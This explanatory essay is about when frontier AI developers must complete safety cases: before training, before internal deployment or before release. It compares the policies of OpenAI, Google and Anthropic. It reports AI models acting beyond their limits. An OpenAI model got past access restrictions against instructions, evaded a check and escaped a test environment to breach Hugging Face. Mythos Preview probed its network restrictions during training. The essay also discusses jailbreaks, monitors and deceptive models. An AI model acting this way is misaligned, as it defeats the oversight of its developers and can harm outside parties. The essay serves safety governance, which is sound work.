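# When safety assurance should be complete: safety cases and dangerous capability thresholds

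## Capability thresholds, safety cases and the stages of a model's life

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what such systems can do at the time. The companies that build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published policies naming levels of ability that would make a model dangerous. The usual example is the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The companies promise to have certain protections in place by the time a model reaches such a level. Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence, that the remaining risk is low enough. Deciding when developers must finish this work is hard because a model passes through several stages before public release, and people can misuse or steal it at most of them.

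### From training run to public release

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers can run it. Developers set the weights by training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection from across the internet. Much of the next stage, post-training, is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Improvements in ability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which is an assessment by an international group of scientists. A test on a freshly pretrained model can therefore understate what the finished model will do.

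The developer usually starts with internal deployment, meaning use by its own staff and systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests and added monitoring.

A limited release often comes next. Selected customers or testers get access, normally through the developer's servers, so the developer can still monitor use and withdraw the model. General release opens it to anyone with an account. Some developers also publish the weights, which they cannot later withdraw.

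The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these steps often overlap and repeat. A developer may well train a released model further and release it again, for example. But someone still has to approve starting or continuing a training run, letting staff use the model, and releasing it. Each of these steps is a decision point if the developer lets it go ahead only after a safety review.

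### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm if the developer added no further safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare it with two alternatives. A compute threshold limits the amount of calculation used in training, which a developer can know before training starts but which is only loosely tied to danger. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm, which is what everyone cares about, but nobody can yet estimate that likelihood reliably. Capability is more closely tied to harm than compute is and easier to assess than risk, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on capability. However, the risk also depends on the number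 of malicious actors, their resources and how prepared society is, and a test of the model alone measures none of these.

Companies word their thresholds for biological weapons differently. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collects the texts. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives a novice, meaning someone with a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop such policies in 2023, suggests a threshold with numbers in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He considers a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the threshold if its advice gives that person a substantial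 chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model has an ability that could cause severe harm. It has to use a stand-in for the real task, because a direct test would mean recruiting novices to build and release a weapon. In the most demanding version that Karnofsky describes, novices attempt laboratory work of similar difficulty with a pathogen that does not spread between humans. In the simplest version, the model answers questions about biology. Those questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them would probably make a poor adviser to a terrorist. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives a general method, which is to start from an unacceptable outcome, work out a strategy for reaching it, and then design a safe "proxy task" that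 a model would have to manage to carry out the strategy. One of its examples is a score above 50 percent on a set of questions about bioweapon development.

Passing such a test is more conclusive than failing it. A model that completes the task has the ability, unless it has memorised the answers, but a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers prompted it badly or that it held back. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do. The strongest elicitation method that Clymer and colleagues knew of in 2024 was to have people perform the task, train the model on those demonstrations and test it again. This can still miss an ability if the model would do the task differently from the demonstrators. Developers can compensate with a margin of safety, by showing that the model also fails at distinctly easier versions of the task.

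A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as refusal training, monitoring, isolation or protection of the weights. Users can get around refusal training with "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that lead the model to break its rules. Anyone who obtains the weights can train the refusals away, so even perfect refusals would depend on keeping the weights secure. Developers can also try to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Karnofsky points out that they would have to do this in full before the training run, because repeating a run is so costly. This safeguard therefore has to be complete before there is a model to test. Since all these measures can fail, developers combine several across training, deployment and later monitoring, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence in depth.

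### What a safety case contains

Test results and a list of safeguards do not justify going ahead without an explanation of why they are enough. A safety case provides that explanation through a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the practice to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s had weakened confidence in the older practice of checking designs against fixed rules. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists more recent adopters, from healthcare to high-rise building safety. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that a safety case can create false assurance, and they concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners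 think they do.

They divide a safety case into four parts, and they sketch each part for an imaginary model open to anyone with a free account.

- Objectives define "safe enough". In the sketch, the yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million.
- Arguments are the claims that, if true, would together show that the model meets the objectives. Here the central claim is that the model does not cross any of several dangerous levels of capability.
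- Evidence supports the claims. The sketch includes evaluation results, expert advice on where the dangerous levels lie, a report from outside testers and a forecast of how much better users could make the model after release.
- Scope fixes the conditions under which the argument holds, including who has access and what monitoring is running. The imaginary developer allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software, and for further training on the order of a tenth of the pretraining compute. Once the model has used up that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

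The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The outcome depends heavily on how much risk the objective allows. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe during a deployment period as an example of an acceptable limit. If the period is a year, that limit is ten thousand times more permissive than the figure in the other sketch. Both numbers are illustrations, and the two papers define catastrophe differently, but a developer could comfortably pass one test and fail the other. Nuclear operators in Britain cannot choose their own limits. Koessler and colleagues report that a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable there, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

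A safety case covers one system in one setting, whereas a company's safety policy covers all its frontier models. Besides showing that it followed its policy, the developer must justify the policy itself, for example by explaining why a model below the chosen thresholds is safe to deploy.

### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments available to a developer into four families, using the puzzle of how someone might show that a robber will not steal a diamond.

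In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. The evidence comes from dangerous capability evaluations. Pistillo (2025) observes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* that company policies built on capability thresholds already rely on this argument implicitly, because they treat a model below the thresholds as safe.

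A control argument relies on outside restrictions, such as isolation or a second model that monitors the first, to contain a model that might be dangerous if left alone. Testers look for the best strategy that a hostile user or the model itself could adopt, and try to show that the restrictions defeat it. The weights must also be secure, because a thief could run the model without the restrictions.

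A trustworthiness argument claims that a model could cause a catastrophe but reliably will not. The developer has to show that good behaviour in tests will continue in use. Rare inputs might trigger bad behaviour that no test sampled, and users may collectively try much harder than the testers did to elicit it. The model might also be behaving well only until it has a better opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues judge that ruling out this last possibility would probably take fundamental advances in research.

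Finally, the head of a security firm might vouch for the diamond. In a deference argument, people rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers that another AI system is safe. The advisers need a trustworthiness argument of their own, so a developer cannot use deference to avoid making one.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the families in roughly this order as models improve. They rate dangerous capability evaluations as practical and potentially strong evidence, but poorly suited to very capable systems. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. An inability argument would then fail however careful the testing, because its main claim would be false. Control arguments may hold for longer, though they weaken if a model can get around its restrictions in ways the testers never thought of. Buhl and colleagues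 found in 2024 that developers had no well-established methods for supporting the three later families, and warned that the stakes would be higher by the time anyone had to rely on those arguments.

The move away from inability arguments is already under way. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as if new models could pose a "high" risk and relying on layers of safeguards (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*). A developer that plans this way no longer counts on the model being too weak. In August 2026, the company called its original 2023 framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

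### If this capability, then these safeguards

The promise to tie safeguards to a model's capabilities dates from 19 September 2023, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect. The policy, which credits the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR), set out "AI safety levels" that require stricter measures for more capable models. These were modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities outstripped the company's security. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) followed a week later and explained the general idea, which is that a developer states what level of capability its current protections can handle, and stops scaling or deploying if its models exceed that level.

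The idea's appeal was partly political. People who expected dangerous capabilities soon would get a way to slow development or deployment, and people who thought the danger remote would give up little beyond the cost of running tests. Karnofsky's 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment called the idea "if-then commitments", a phrase he credits to an earlier paper. If a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. Karnofsky acknowledged that there was little mature science behind the tests or the mitigations, and that voluntary promises were unlikely to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, nine of which used capability thresholds.

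The formula does not specify Y. In its 2023 example about biological weapons, METR called for restrictions reliable enough that no user could get help with a weapon, and security strong enough to keep the model's weights from malicious actors. A safety case would add a reviewed argument that these measures are sufficient.

It also leaves open which step has to wait. METR wanted the security in place before the developer built such a model, and the restrictions before the developer deployed it, including internally. Anthropic similarly required containment measures before training and deployment measures before internal or external use. Pistillo proposes a safety case at a minimum of three points: before further development, before internal deployment and before external deployment.

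How early a company must start work on safeguards depends on how long they take to build and how soon the dangerous capability arrives. A company can therefore start too late even if it knows which safeguards it needs and before which step. Karnofsky imagines a company that expects a dangerous capability in a certain number of years and staffs its safety teams to be ready by then. Anthropic has said that its security, red-teaming and interpretability teams had to expand hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of meeting its own standard in time.

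## Why assurance might be due before training or internal use, not only before release

A car maker can finish its crash tests shortly before a car goes on sale, because until then the car endangers hardly anyone. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) accepts that pattern for products whose main danger is to the customer. It objects to company policies that follow the same pattern for powerful AI, which can endanger the public while the developer is only storing it or using it in-house. The argument for an earlier deadline runs like this:

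1. A model can cause severe harm before release, through theft of its weights, through internal deployment, or through its own actions during training and testing.
2. Safeguards that a developer applies only at release do not cover those routes.
3. The developer must therefore complete the safety case before the earliest step at which the harm is possible.

Both premises are fairly strong for models near a capability threshold, but the inference is weaker. It holds only if a developer can complete a safety case that early. The conclusion also sets a single deadline, although most safety cases cover several kinds of harm.

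### Can a model cause severe harm before release?

A model can be stolen whenever its weights are stored, even if nobody is using it. METR points out that this makes training harder to undo than use. A developer can end the risk from customers or staff by withdrawing their access, but the weights are still on its computers and still worth stealing. METR bases this argument on the motives of thieves and does not cite an actual theft. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) add in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that outsiders would probably find a model in internal use no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. The months before release may therefore not be especially exposed to theft. But a thief who succeeds during those months still gets the model, so this does not justify waiting until release to complete assurance.

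A company can use a model internally for months before launching it. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 in-house for roughly six months before its launch, and Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Staff sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Internal systems may also have capabilities such as reading the company's private code, starting training runs and directing other AI systems (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). An employee could misuse such a model, or the model could misbehave unprompted, for example by tampering with the data or code that will shape its successors. Delaney and colleagues warn that this damage could compound and be hard to detect.

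The long-running model that OpenAI described in July 2026 acted without permission before release, though on a much smaller scale. Staff told it to post some results only to an internal channel. It instead followed the instructions of a public contest, got past restrictions meant to block outside access, and published the results. Earlier models had given up when they met those restrictions. On another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and evaded a check that had blocked its first attempt.

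Tests built for models that work for shorter periods can miss such failures. Many safeguards also judge one action at a time, but here each step could look acceptable while the sequence did not. While access was paused, OpenAI added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, so it restored limited access.

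The known harm was slight. Other contestants saw the method in the published results and used it. The account is good evidence that a model can break its restrictions before release, but only indirect evidence that it could do severe damage.

Similar behaviour has occurred even earlier, during training. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records of Mythos Preview's behaviour in reinforcement learning and described the results in the model's system card, a public report on its testing and safety. The model tried to get around network restrictions to reach the internet in about 0.05 percent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent of episodes. In every instance that Anthropic observed, the model used the access only as a shortcut to complete its assigned task. Anthropic nevertheless warns that, without further progress, its current methods could easily be inadequate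 to prevent catastrophic actions by significantly more advanced systems.

A weak model may do little damage even if it evades every restriction, so the first premise matters for models that have a dangerous ability or may gain one during training. For those models, severe harm before release is still a prediction, but the behaviour that would lead to it has already occurred.

### Why safeguards at release do not cover these routes

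Most release safeguards, such as request filters, account limits and misuse monitoring, control what customers can do with a model. They do not cover a thief running the weights on other computers or a model acting on its own during training, and an employee may have a version that never refuses. Company policies already recognise part of this problem. METR compared them and found that they list protection of the weights separately from deployment safeguards.

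Some safeguards can help both before and after release if the developer finishes them early. For example, weeks before the public announcement of Mythos Preview, an early version refused to help steal model weights even when Anthropic's testers pressed it. The problem with such safeguards is just that the developer might leave them until release.

Developers have a reason to accept weaker safeguards in-house. Kwon and Casper observe that the company controls the environment and that its users are employees, not anonymous strangers. This reasonably addresses worries about casual misuse, but not about theft or a model that does something nobody asked for.

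Many regulations have the same gap. Kwon and Casper trace it to product regulation, which rests on the assumptions that development ends before deployment begins, that danger comes from use outside the company, and that legal duties start when a product enters the market. Mythos Preview fits those assumptions badly. Anthropic gave it to selected partners for defensive security work and decided against general release, so a review due only at general release would never have taken place, even though Anthropic's staff used the model widely.

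METR says testing before release can still prevent many harms, including customers' use of a model for cybercrime, and calls such testing probably necessary but not sufficient.

### How much has to be finished, and when

At a minimum, METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, prioritize securing model weights before developing even more powerful models, and avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle. This falls short of the argument's conclusion, because METR does not ask for a complete safety case at each point. The podcast host Rob Wiblin reported in May 2026 that METR had since begun assessing unreleased models inside companies.

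*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas. The technical team would have to present a safety case to a board before pretraining, after pretraining, before internal deployment, and before giving the model access to more systems, data or computing power. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved.

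*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more gradual route for private companies. They would first notify the government of planned training runs. Later they might have to submit a structured case that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually get approval for it, as people already must for some high-risk biological experiments and for rocket launches.

### Arguing about a model that does not exist yet

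A safety case written before training can't include test results from the model itself, which looks like a serious problem for any deadline that early.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) suggests that developers write a risk assessment before starting a training run. To do this, they can test weaker models, both from previous runs and from experiments leading up to the new one, and use the results to try to forecast what the planned run will produce. During the run, they can test the unfinished model at regular intervals. If they are not confident that they can train a safe model at the planned scale, they can train a smaller one.

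*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, bases the protection needed during training on the abilities the developer predicts, with a buffer for abilities somewhat beyond the prediction. The developer has a reason to predict accurately, because overestimating means paying for unnecessary protection and underestimating risks a pause or closer scrutiny.

The forecasts are only partly reliable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports that developers can predict a model's overall error rate before training, but that individual abilities can appear suddenly and depart from the extrapolated trend. One statistical model uses measurements taken during training to predict later reward hacking, in which an AI model games its scoring instead of doing the task properly. It scores 0.82 on a scale where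 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a forecast would be a useful warning sign, but it falls far short of ruling out a catastrophe, and a developer can take the measurements only once training has begun.

A developer can depend less on forecasts by limiting what any model could do in its training environment. It can cut the training computers off from the internet, keep passwords and keys out of the model's reach, and guard the weights. It can also have people test these defenses by attacking them before the run starts. A safety case based on such limits is a control argument, and the developer can gather much of the evidence for it without the new model.

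Restrictions that had stopped earlier models did not stop OpenAI's long-running model, which was more persistent. A developer that had tested the restrictions only on those earlier models would have been too confident. Testing with human attackers and leaving a generous buffer should help, but nobody can be sure by how much.

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the project should not proceed without a safety case, but concedes that watertight cases for very advanced models may be impossible before training, and concludes that pauses are likely. Developers can pause training. OpenAI stopped training its Astra model for two weeks in 2026, according to a report quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

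### Learning about a model by using it

An early review can also hinder safety research, because some failures appear only when many people use the model for real work. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview is the best evidence for this objection. The company had previously let staff use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Because Mythos Preview showed signs of a large jump in ability, the company restricted it to a small testing group for 24 hours. A team from several departments ran about a dozen sets of tests, found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

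The review missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic explains that many of the worst behaviours are rare, so testers need many sessions to see one. It adds that a small group cannot reproduce the variety of work that a whole company gives a model, and that the one-day limit encouraged testers to look for the most blatant failures. Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and intends to repeat it.

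OpenAI concludes from its own case that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It favours "iterative deployment", in which a developer starts with limited access, monitors use closely, and fixes problems before widening access. Banning all internal use until the safety case is complete would deprive the developer of evidence it needs to complete the case.

A reasonable reply is that a safety case covers a stated use in a stated setting, so a developer could write a narrow case for a few dozen staff using the model in an isolated environment with every session monitored, and a more demanding one for use across the company. The narrow case would supply evidence for the broader one. In both companies' accounts, staff discovered the model's misbehavior through monitoring that was already running. The narrow case would at least have to show that the monitoring works and that someone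 can stop the model in time.

Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer argue that internal deployment adds no meaningful risk beyond what publicly available AI systems and other tools already pose, not that the risk is zero. This could be easy to argue for a small update to a public model, but it would be hard for a model like Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities went far beyond those of its predecessors. Early review matters most for models like that.

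Learning from failures also requires surviving them. OpenAI could fix its safeguards because the failures were small and it could withdraw access. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that learning from failures may not work for AI systems more powerful than people, since losing control of them would be irreversible. Passing an early review can also make a developer overconfident. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. Anthropic's worst surprises came after its 24-hour review had found nothing that justified stopping.

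A deadline of "before internal deployment" can also be hard to apply in practice, because internal deployment may not start at a single moment. Kwon and Casper note that companies can keep adjusting an internal system and connecting it to others, without a launch date that could trigger a review. Delaney and colleagues would therefore require an updated safety case whenever the model becomes more able or more inclined to cause harm, or has more opportunity to do so.

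### Different harms, different deadlines

Suppose a developer expects its next model to be able to help a novice make a biological weapon and to break into computer systems without human help. The developer has to decide when the safeguards against each danger are due.

Outside customers cannot misuse the model until they have access, so safeguards against customer misuse are due by the first external release, even a limited one. By then the developer needs refusals that hold up against determined users, monitoring of accounts, and tests of both. It can do most of this work after training, when the finished model is available. Requiring finished customer monitoring before the training run would delay training without preventing any customer misuse. The exception is filtering the training data, which has to come before the run.

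Safeguards against unauthorised action by the model are due earlier. In ordinary pretraining, the model only predicts text and has no tools. The danger grows once the developer lets it run commands, which can happen during reinforcement learning or testing. Before the first such session, the developer needs an isolated environment, monitoring of the training run, and people with the authority to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff stop the run and require senior approval only to prolong the halt.

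The developer then needs a further argument before internal deployment, when staff will connect the model to real code and systems. By then, the developer has evidence of how the model behaved in training. Delaney and colleagues recommend combining evidence on ability, inclination and opportunity, so that the case still holds if one of the three arguments fails. Even good customer filters add almost nothing to the case for internal deployment.

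Some safeguards against biological misuse are also due before release, because people other than customers could get access to the model. An employee with a helpful-only version could get the same advice months before release, so access controls and staff monitoring need to be in place before internal deployment. Someone who steals the weights doesn't need an account, so the weights need to be protected before the training run produces a model worth stealing, which may be well before the run ends.

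## What company policies and laws require, and by when

Company policies partly follow this order. OpenAI and Google both promise to protect the weights of a dangerous model while they are still developing it, and leave most customer safeguards until release. They differ most on the stage in between, when the company's own staff use the model. The laws add less than one might expect from how many there are, because most of them require a developer to publish its policy and findings, which it can do without a finished argument that its model is safe.

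### OpenAI's rules for High and Critical models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes a known kind of severe harm significantly more likely, while a Critical model could cause an unprecedented kind. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help.

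For a High model, OpenAI must have security controls during development and sufficient safeguards before deployment. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

For a High model, the risk area determines whether safeguards are due before internal or external deployment. Safeguards against biological misuse are due only before external deployment. In cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment. It reasons that a model able to get past isolation and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. For self-improvement, the High threshold triggers only the security requirement. OpenAI may also ask for a report on misalignment safeguards if a High model in any area can carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

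A Capabilities Report with the test results must be ready before deployment. An internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group uses it to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff must also write a Safeguards Report before deployment. In it, they list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each one with safeguards, give evidence that the safeguards work and assess the remaining risk. This is most of what a safety case contains. The group can recommend deployment or ask for more testing or stronger safeguards, but the company's leaders make the final decision.

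OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even before any formal finding. The rule is sensible, but OpenAI specifies no number of months or level of likelihood, so it is hard to say when the company would have broken it.

OpenAI promised to halt further development of Critical models in all three areas until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, it had not settled what those measures would be, but it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. The update was still only planned on 18 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed the designation, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

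Under the literal wording, the halt ends once OpenAI has *specified* a standard, which is much easier than meeting one. OpenAI probably has to meet the standard too, because the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of a Critical model during development. But a company that waits until the model has arrived will have an expensive training run on hold until the standard is written.

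### The checks OpenAI added during 2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then added requirements for steps that come before release.

Some of them apply to training. Monitoring must now cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The first layer of monitoring inspects the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces and passes possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an urgent alert. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the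 alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the chief scientist's explanation that monitoring was not running on the escaped model because the company had underestimated what it could do. The same problem can affect any rule based on thresholds, because a developer that turns on safeguards only when it expects a dangerous ability will leave them off when it underestimates the model. Monitoring every model above a fairly modest capability level depends less on accurate forecasts, but it also means monitoring many models that would have caused no trouble.

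OpenAI also says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs while it raised the safety and security requirements for their training environment, and restarted the largest on 28 August. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said in September that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though the company was still writing the framework for this documentation.

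OpenAI also added a requirement for staff use. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, describes a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment" of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI calls the evaluation "blocking" in its safety overview for the model, so staff could not start using Astra until it was done. The 2025 framework had no equivalent for a model's general alignment. Its closest rule, on misalignment safeguards for High cyber models, applied only to large-scale internal use.

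OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out a schedule with three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, both the model and its safeguards need a safety review, according to 日本時事新聞's news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or decline to release the model.

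During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can prevent harm yet. Frontier models train without a connection to the internet. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and this works even if the researcher who wrote the program did not include a way to halt it.

Internal deployment starts when staff take the model out of isolation and use it for ordinary work. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. Before this happens, OpenAI tests for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of real coding work to measure how the new model tends to behave. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor. A model that cheats is easier to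 catch if it writes out its intention in its reasoning. The filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons must also be running before internal deployment, in the same configuration that the public will get.

That last requirement applies a release safeguard as early as internal deployment, which helps with the employee who wants dangerous advice months before launch. The schedule also addresses part of Kwon and Casper's complaint that internal deployment has no clear starting moment, because OpenAI has chosen the model's exit from isolation as the start. Researchers can still use the model inside the isolated environment before the review, so the review precedes only the riskier staff use.

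Before external release, OpenAI runs further alignment and safety tests, carries out automated attacks on the model's defences and publishes a system card. For its most capable models, it also has outsiders test the model and re-examines the warnings its monitors raised during internal use. After release, it investigates accounts for misuse and looks into any safeguard failure, whether or not it harmed anyone.

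OpenAI's 2025 framework focused on releasing High-capability models and left the rules for Critical-capability models to be filled in later. By the end of 2026, OpenAI had described a review before a model moves to each new stage.

### Google's rule depends on who could cause the harm

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) is the clearest example of a company setting different deadlines for different harms. Google calls its main capability thresholds "critical capability levels". This version added lower "tracked" levels, at which a model could cause significant but not severe harm.

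For misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, deployment safeguards must be in place before external release. Google explicitly exempts internal deployment and further development from this requirement because it thinks background checks and access restrictions already address the risk of employees misusing a model.

The rule is stricter for models that can do AI research or might undermine human control, because safeguards are due before "high-risk internal deployment" as well as before external release. Google applies that term to staff uses that could enable a severe threat, and gives the examples of building the company's security infrastructure and automating AI research. Asking the same model to summarise a document would presumably not trigger the review.

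Once a model reaches a critical capability level, Google's staff must add a safety case to the assessment of remaining risk. The deployment can go ahead only if an internal governance body reviews the case and finds the risk acceptable. Google therefore requires a finished safety case at one decision point for misuse and at two for AI research ability. At the lower tracked levels, it requires the risk assessment and the review but no safety case.

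Under Google's policy, further development of a model depends only on the security of its weights and does not have to wait for deployment safeguards. This applies even at Google's highest level of research ability, where a model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI at about the same cost. Google measures security on a scale from RAND, a research organisation, that grades protection by the strength of the attacker it should hold off. It recommends level 2 with extra measures for the misuse thresholds, level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can fully automate research teams.

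These are recommendations, and Google can judge weaker security adequate if that security matches what other companies use for similar models, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google also says level 4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

Google might not know that an internal review is due until after staff have started using a model. The only full capability assessment with a fixed deadline comes before a new model's first external deployment, and by then the model may have been in high-risk internal use for months. Google does say that it assesses models throughout development as appropriate. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels to warn that a later model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a predecessor set off an alert, the company should have a response plan ready. If it did not,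 perhaps because the new model was a larger jump than usual, staff could start using the new model under Google's rules before anyone had established that a review was needed.

A model reaches Google's first level of AI research acceleration when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster as a result. Nobody can observe that until the model has been in internal use for some time. OpenAI has a similar measure for Critical self-improvement, a fivefold speed-up sustained over several months, but it calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a research agent of superhuman ability. A safety case that must be complete before internal deployment needs a leading indicator of that kind.

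Google also says that it may decide on specific safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold, since it cannot always anticipate which ones will suit models beyond the current frontier. That is reasonable for the details, but it is hard to reconcile with a deadline at the same threshold, because Google would have to hold the model back while it chose, built and tested the safeguards.

Google can skip the full assessment before a low-risk external release to a small number of trusted testers if its governance body finds that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. At a critical level, that finding has to include a safety case. This is close to the narrow case for limited use discussed above, but it also assumes that the model is dangerous. Outside testers can then gather evidence before the full review without anyone first having to prove that the model is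 weak.

### When another company has already released a similar model

Both companies allow themselves to require less if a rival's model is already available with weaker protection. The reasoning is that a cautious developer prevents little harm if an attacker can use the rival's model instead.

OpenAI may lower its own requirement only if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

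Google considers rival models when it assesses remaining risk, along with other factors such as the size of the deployment and the history of similar incidents. It does not require itself to announce when the comparison with rival models affected its assessment.

Safeguards that were insufficient in March could therefore be sufficient in April, even if the model has not changed. This makes some sense for customer misuse, where the attacker can choose between models, but much less for a model that might sabotage its developer's own code, because a rival's unsafe model does not lower that risk. OpenAI's requirement that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should account for this difference, if the company applies it to each area of risk separately.

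### Anthropic's move away from a fixed deadline

Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, still required safeguards for both training and deployment, as the 2023 original had. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would compare later models with it during pretraining and pause training of any that matched or exceeded its capabilities until the security was ready.

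In version 3, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise, which it thought unworkable for one company in a competitive field. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. It also adds a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

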